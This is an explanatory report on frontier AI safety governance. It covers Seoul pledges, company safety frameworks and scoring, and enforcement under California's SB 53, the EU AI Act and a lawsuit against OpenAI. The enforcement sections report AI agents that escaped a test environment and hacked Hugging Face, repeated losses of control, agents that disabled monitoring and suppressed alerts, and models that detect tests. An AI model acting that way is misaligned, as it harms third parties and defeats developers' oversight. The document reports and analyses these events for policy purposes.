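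On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. In an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, the signatories called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name each outside tester and give the dates of its tests.

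Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

Whether Google kept its word depends on the commitment. The Seoul text requires companies to report publicly on their models but sets no deadline, so publishing a report late arguably still complies. Companies must also assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. They need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI's background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, claims only that Google violated "the spirit" of this commitment.

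PauseAI's stronger charge concerns Google's promise to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google refused to answer that question in April and answered it only in August, under pressure from Parliament and the press. The promise had no deadline, but the refusal and delay are still hard to reconcile with it. The "experimental" label is a poor excuse for the missing report, since it did not reduce the number of people who could use the model.

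A fixed deadline would have avoided much of this dispute. SB 53 requires developers whose models exceed the compute threshold to publish the report by the day of deployment, so publishing three weeks late would probably break the law.

Like Google, OpenAI and xAI released products without publishing safety reports at the time. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying that its other models were more capable and GPT-4.1 was therefore "not a frontier model". That position is defensible under the pledges, which apply only to the most advanced models. In late August 2025, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July.

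### What pledges can and cannot do

Pledges have helped to set expectations for responsible developers. Governments went from asking companies for a general list of good practices in 2023 to asking for a specific document by a set date in 2024. California and the EU then built rules around the same kind of document. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared only three policies, and the number has since risen to twelve. Several companies published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

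A pledge can also cover companies in several countries sooner than a law can. Companies based in China, South Korea and the Gulf agreed to the same text in Seoul as their American rivals, and no law on frontier models yet applies in all of their home countries.

Companies have been slower to give government testers early access. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to pre-release testing. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Testing has since expanded in Britain and the United States, but the Gemini case shows that a company can still wait until after launch to share a model with testers.

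That choice is the basic weakness of a pledge. A government cannot use a pledge to demand documents showing whether a company has complied, or to make it delay a release. Companies that never signed have no obligations, and signatories that take time to test carefully may fall behind rivals that don't. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune that the late reports showed companies were releasing models too quickly "in their competitive rush to dominate the field". He concluded that lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements that companies could not shirk.

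### When a broken promise becomes deception

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may also break consumer protection law if it has misled people about what it does. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

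If a developer told customers that independent experts test every model before release, then launched one that no outsider had seen, the FTC would have a plausible case against it. The statement would be specific and false, and a hospital or bank might have relied on it when choosing a supplier. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a developer that had promised only to "work toward information sharing", because almost any effort would satisfy those words.

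It is also difficult to show that a company misled customers with a promise made at a summit, since most customers will never have read it. The case is stronger if the company repeats the promise in its marketing, or says it is keeping a commitment when it is not. Promises are harder to challenge than claims about the present, because a company that sincerely meant to publish a report and later changed its mind has broken its word but did not necessarily mislead anyone when it made the promise.

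The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, and investors may sue over false statements that affected a company's share price.

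SB 53's ban on false statements gives California's attorney general a more direct way to seek penalties from the largest developers, because the state does not have to show that any customer relied on what the company said.

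## What do the companies' own safety frameworks commit them to?

Safety frameworks commit companies to test their most capable models for a few catastrophic risks and to add safeguards when the tests suggest danger. They seldom commit a company to stop. The company decides what counts as dangerous, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic have also revised their frameworks so that some promises depend on what their competitors do.

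### How a framework works

Under most frameworks, the company describes a capability that would make a model dangerous, called a capability threshold, and tests new models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must apply certain safeguards, and senior staff then decide whether to release the model.

OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. The highest threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is "Critical". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model reaches it for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

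In early August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It added safeguards without waiting for a firm answer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger encryption of the model's weights and monitoring for risky actions. OpenAI also paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the monitoring at about 20 per cent.

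OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to test Astra before release. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Two days later it began releasing the model with stronger safeguards.

The framework affected how OpenAI handled Astra, since the company interrupted its work because of a threshold it had set more than a year earlier. But OpenAI itself ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided to release Astra.

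Testing is becoming harder to rely on. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Companies also rely more on judgement. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

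### Three company policies compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds the company first set out in 2023. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

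| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
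| Outside review | Compulsory for some reports on the most capable models | If OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | At the company's discretion |
| If safeguards are not ready | Must delay only in certain competitive situations; may delay in others | Withholds the model, or halts development at the Critical level; may relax this if a rival releases a dangerous model | Withholds the model until an internal body accepts the case for its safety |

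Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The safeguards for models that reach this threshold include classifiers (separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers), rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection of the model's weights. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind do.

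The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to define a dangerous capability precisely. One way for a model to reach it is to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computation. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. But in July 2026 Anthropic said the threshold would not apply if AI was greatly speeding up research while other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic wants the threshold to identify runaway self-improvement, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

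All three companies make the final decision themselves. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. If its reasoning depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the directors, must also approve it. OpenAI's board can reverse decisions by the company's leadership.

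Anthropic makes the firmest promise of outside review, but it is narrow. The company must have outsiders review a Risk Report if one of the models has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can also request a review. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound.

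### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. A framework that never mentions a maximum risk scores zero on that criterion.

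The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company so that staff follow the rules. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed all 780 scores. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than loose ones such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would have scored 54.

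Much of the frameworks' weakness was vague wording, which left outsiders unable to predict what a company would do. Most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance.

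Independent oversight was also scarce. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The immaturity of AI science does not easily explain these gaps, because most companies had not adopted governance measures that at least one competitor already had. A company that copied its peers' best provisions would have scored 75 per cent on governance, while the median was 20 per cent.

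The study scored what companies wrote, so it could underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate one that ignores its promises. It also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process would work, so a company could get credit for setting a threshold that was far too high. The scores involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent.

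The benchmark was also deliberately demanding, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, so a score of 34 per cent should not be read as a failing mark. The gap between 18 and 54 per cent is more informative because it measures companies against what their competitors have already promised.

The scores are now partly out of date because the study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026.

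### A different ranking in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies' safety practices more broadly, with safety frameworks as one of six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D. SaferAI also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but it scored Meta's framework above Google DeepMind's, at 21 per cent to 20.

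The difference arises mostly from what each assessment counts. Meta's framework sets out specific scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index also covers factors such as safety research, on which Google DeepMind does better. A regulator enforcing a company's framework can use only its written promises, even if the company does more for safety in practice.

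### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, barred the release of any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the April 2025 version, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

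The first change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after OpenAI added safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards. Under either version, a model with dangerous capabilities but strong protections could have qualified for release. The clause on competitors did loosen the framework, because it allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements for a reason unrelated to its own model.

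In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised that if it used the clause, it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause has some logic, since withholding a model does less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if several companies adopt such clauses, each can cite another's release as a reason to relax its safeguards. SaferAI warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

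The 2025 version also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria for inclusion, and that it could deal with the problem by restricting political uses of its models and monitoring for violations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced, and his *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* pointed out that the company's earlier Critical threshold had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Terms of service seem a weak defence against such a model.

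The revision also improved parts of the framework. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as clearer than the first about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the danger that a model might act against OpenAI's wishes while staff use it internally. Its main criticism is that OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

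In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would write a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation. OpenAI was still writing a framework to turn these guidelines into rules.

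### Anthropic's pledge to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required the company to have the necessary safeguards before deploying a model above a threshold.

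Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended this unconditional commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy describes when the company must still delay. Anthropic must delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards and Anthropic's own are weaker.

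The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in a close race where some competitors are careless, however great the danger, and this may be the case that matters most. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause, and the company says it would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic's reason is that one company cannot control the total risk from AI. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument assumes that competitors would not slow down in response and that Anthropic's own progress does not push them to go faster. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" when it gave up the commitment.

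Critics see the change as a company releasing itself from a promise just as keeping it might become expensive. Policy advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of actions that he thought conflicted with Anthropic's reputation for safety, alongside its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with his own list of costly decisions, including support for SB 53, strict filters against biological misuse and a delay to the Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but they do not restore the fixed standard that outsiders could have used to criticize the company if its intentions changed.

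Anthropic did slow down later in 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it postponed initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay shows that a company can pause alone and tolerate the setback, at least briefly, in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American developers. Amodei also called for a law that would let regulators block training or release when the risks were unacceptable. Such a law would address the competitive problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge.

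Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which Anthropic publicly grades its progress. One goal was an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The roadmap gives outsiders more to check than a vague promise would, but Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments" and can change them.

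### The incentive to write vaguely

California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because it penalizes large developers for breaking specific promises. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days past the three-month limit in its policy. It then extended the limit to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. The lapse caused Anthropic only some embarrassment at the time, but a similar one could lead to a penalty under SB 53.

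Companies also have legitimate reasons to avoid detail. Anthropic said that some test methods it specified in 2023 had become outdated, and that rushing to meet the three-month limit had made its evaluations worse. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company loosened its wording to improve its tests or to escape a duty. SaferAI argues that companies need to publish logs of their changes, with reasons, so that outsiders can tell the difference.

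SB 53's duty to publish and justify material changes comes close to this. A case from before the law suggests how much the duty would help. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for dangerous models so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees unusually skilled at theft. Eight days later, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic published the change immediately and argued that theft by insiders contributed little to the risks in question, which is all SB 53 would have required.

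In the other case, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. A company that made the same change to a framework already in force under SB 53 would have to explain the change publicly. That might deter some companies, though the statute sets no standard for the quality of the explanation.

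The duty to justify changes does not require a company to clarify a framework that was vague from the start, because there is no change to explain. The duty also does not define what counts as a breach. An allegation that OpenAI broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex depended partly on an ambiguous passage in the framework.

Companies also limit their legal exposure by writing compliance documents separate from their safety policies. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and says in its scaling policy that it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that differ from the policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law.

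This arrangement lets a company keep an ambitious voluntary policy without risking a fine each time it falls short. But the attorney general may then be unable to enforce the stricter promises. Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than its scaling policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. The attorney general could still act if a company made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it appeared in.

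The legal documents can cover risks that a company's voluntary framework omits. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess.

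## Have the binding rules been enforced?

By early December 2026, no frontier developer was known to have paid a penalty under California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could not fine model providers until August. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and South Korea has deferred most of its fines.

California has sued OpenAI over the safety of its model testing, but under older state laws. No court or regulator has ruled on any of the disputed points below.

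| Subject | What OpenAI accepts | What its critics allege |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The model reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI's framework was ambiguous | OpenAI left out safeguards that the framework required |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Its agents escaped a test and broke into another company | OpenAI could have foreseen the attack and missed or ignored warnings |
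| Other incidents | It lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the state | OpenAI is withholding details, and the problem may be larger |

### The claim that OpenAI broke its own framework

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Within days, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

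The framework calls for special safeguards when a model reaches that level, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI denied any breach. It said that the extra safeguards are needed only if a model has both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, which is the ability to work independently for long periods. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model.

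OpenAI's position therefore depends partly on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, which the company said it used because it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence that the new model lacked the kind of autonomy the framework meant, though it doesn't prove that the model had it.

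The timing also counts against OpenAI. SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks, so OpenAI could have openly added a condition about autonomy. Nolan reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, thought a breach would be more embarrassing because the law requires so little. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

If the dispute reached a court, good faith might protect OpenAI from a charge of making false statements about its compliance, because the California Legislature excused such statements when they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. It made no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The statute also does not specify how courts should interpret an unclear passage. Contract law often resolves ambiguity against whoever drafted the text, and a court could do the same here.

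The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding has followed. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance, so the parties to a similar dispute today might first argue about which document the state can enforce.

### The attack on Hugging Face

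In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models when AI agents running on them left their closed test environment. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

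OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 and a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention when agents misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. It also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports.

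### Did OpenAI have to report it under SB 53?

SB 53 requires a developer to report an event to the state within 15 days only if it is a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways. The analysis below assumes that the models exceeded the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

One definition covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury. The attack is not known to have injured anyone. California separately alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Even if that access had exposed the weights of the company's best model, the definition would apply only if someone was killed or injured as a result.

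Another definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The agents' behaviour closely fits the law's description of such a risk, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the harm must also amount to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The law counts intangible property, so destroyed data might qualify, but there is no public sign of damage on that scale. Because the size of the harm is part of what makes a risk catastrophic, it would be a strained reading to say that the risk materializes as soon as the dangerous behaviour causes any harm.

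The law also covers cases where losing control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without an injury, however, none of those events was reportable on this ground.

The remaining definition does not require an injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

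Agents that leave a closed environment have subverted a control, but they have not necessarily deceived anyone. The law covers only deception of the developer, so deceiving Hugging Face would not count. California alleges that OpenAI's models hide their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors, but the state would need evidence that this happened in July.

The other two conditions are easier to meet. The agents were being tested when they escaped, but the exception covers only tests meant to provoke deception, not tests of hacking ability. The agents also attacked another company for days before OpenAI found out, which is fairly strong evidence of increased risk, though OpenAI could respond that the attack was far from causing a catastrophe.

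The duty to report therefore depended almost entirely on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, which is a poor measure of how serious the attack was. If agents caused $900 million of damage at a power company but hurt nobody and deceived nobody at OpenAI, SB 53 would not require a report. The shorter 24-hour deadline for imminent danger does not change this, because it applies only to events that meet one of the four definitions.

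A later discovery may fit the deception definition better. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. The discovery involves the company's own monitoring, and the agents were not in a test of deception. A regulator would still have to decide whether suppressing an alert is deceptive and whether it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

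Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report about either event, because incident reports are confidential. From 2027, the attorney general must also produce an annual summary of reports from employees, without identifying details. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same four definitions, so the same questions would arise there if a similar attack happened in 2027.

### California's case against OpenAI

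In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack. At the end of that month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

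On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. One of the state's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately removed or left out safeguards while it trained and tested models. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped.

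The state's stronger argument is that testing a model without safeguards requires a more secure environment and closer monitoring, and that OpenAI promised both but did not provide them. Removing safeguards during a test is not improper in itself.

The other claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). Nuisance law traditionally covers problems such as pollution and blocked roads. The court will have to decide whether a risk of future hacking is similar enough to these, and whether the incidents so far show that the risk is substantial.

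California does not appear to have made a separate claim against OpenAI under SB 53, its frontier AI law. The first page of the state's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute, and neither that page nor the introduction mentions SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Several of the allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. California says that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety, broke its own internal policies and, according to NPR, discouraged employees from speaking up. SB 53 expressly leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the state can use them alongside it.

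The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not mention. California is seeking court orders that would require OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. It also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return money or property gained through unfair competition. The state does not have to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident to win these remedies.

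The state is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every affected user. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to surrender profits, would probably cost the company more.

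OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their own systems hacked into places they should not have. These findings support OpenAI's objection to being singled out, but they do not address the charge that it misled the public, and they may help California show that the danger was foreseeable.

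*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so.

Whoever is right, the state depends heavily on OpenAI for basic facts. OpenAI supplied the state's figure of more than 80 losses of control, which is higher than the number it had disclosed publicly or the number outside researchers had found. The seriousness of these events is unknown, so the figure does not mean there were 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

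### A private lawsuit against five developers

Four days before California sued, four non-profit groups released a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, seeks a court order but no money. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so private groups have to use another law.

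The groups list incidents reported in the press, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. They argue that the developers do not fully understand their systems, cannot reliably control them and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. In support, they quote the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said there is about a 25 per cent chance of AI going "really, really badly".

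The non-profits' case is much broader than California's and probably harder to win. The state can point to particular statements and to failures in one company's testing. The non-profits want a court to restrain five companies because of a technical problem that nobody has fully solved, and they would have to persuade a judge that an order could be effective and specific enough to enforce. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs, unlike the state, must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging.

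### Questions from Brussels and Washington

By November 2026, the European Commission was seeking more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. The Commission has announced no finding or fine.

Europe's rules cover the Hugging Face attack more directly than California's do. The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody has been hurt. The Commission would not need to determine whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

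OpenAI could still dispute whether the duty covered the models involved. The agents used both GPT-5.6 and an unreleased model, and the EU's rules apply more clearly to a model on the market than to an experimental one under test. OpenAI could also object to a fine for conduct that ended before 2 August, when the Commission's power to impose fines began. It had announced the attack 12 days before that date, although the duties had applied for almost a year. The Commission would have a stronger case over later events, or over a misleading answer to a formal request for information.

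The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI developers in 2026, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The statements at issue in California could also matter to the federal investigation, because the commission polices deceptive claims. It has not announced any order over frontier safety, and without an order it usually cannot seek a fine for deception.

The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic was the strongest federal action of the year, but it was based on export law, so it did not test any frontier safety rule.

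### How large are the possible penalties?

OpenAI said its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, which is about $38,000 a minute. The table shows how long the company would need at that rate to take in revenue equal to the maximum penalty under several laws.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time for OpenAI to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
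| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, as applied in the state's lawsuit | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | 4 seconds |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $21,000) | 33 seconds |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (about $600 million) | 11 days |

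The European figure is approximate because it is based on annualized revenue, which projects a recent period over a full year, while the Act uses a company's actual turnover. A percentage has the advantage of growing with the company. If OpenAI's revenue doubled, the largest possible European fine would double to $1.2 billion, while SB 53's maximum penalty would stay the same, equal to 13 minutes of revenue.

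A penalty deters a company if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with OpenAI's revenue skips a promised test to release a model a week early, and the early release raises that week's revenue by 1 per cent. The developer would gain about $3.8 million. A single penalty under SB 53 would not outweigh that gain even if the state were certain to discover the violation.

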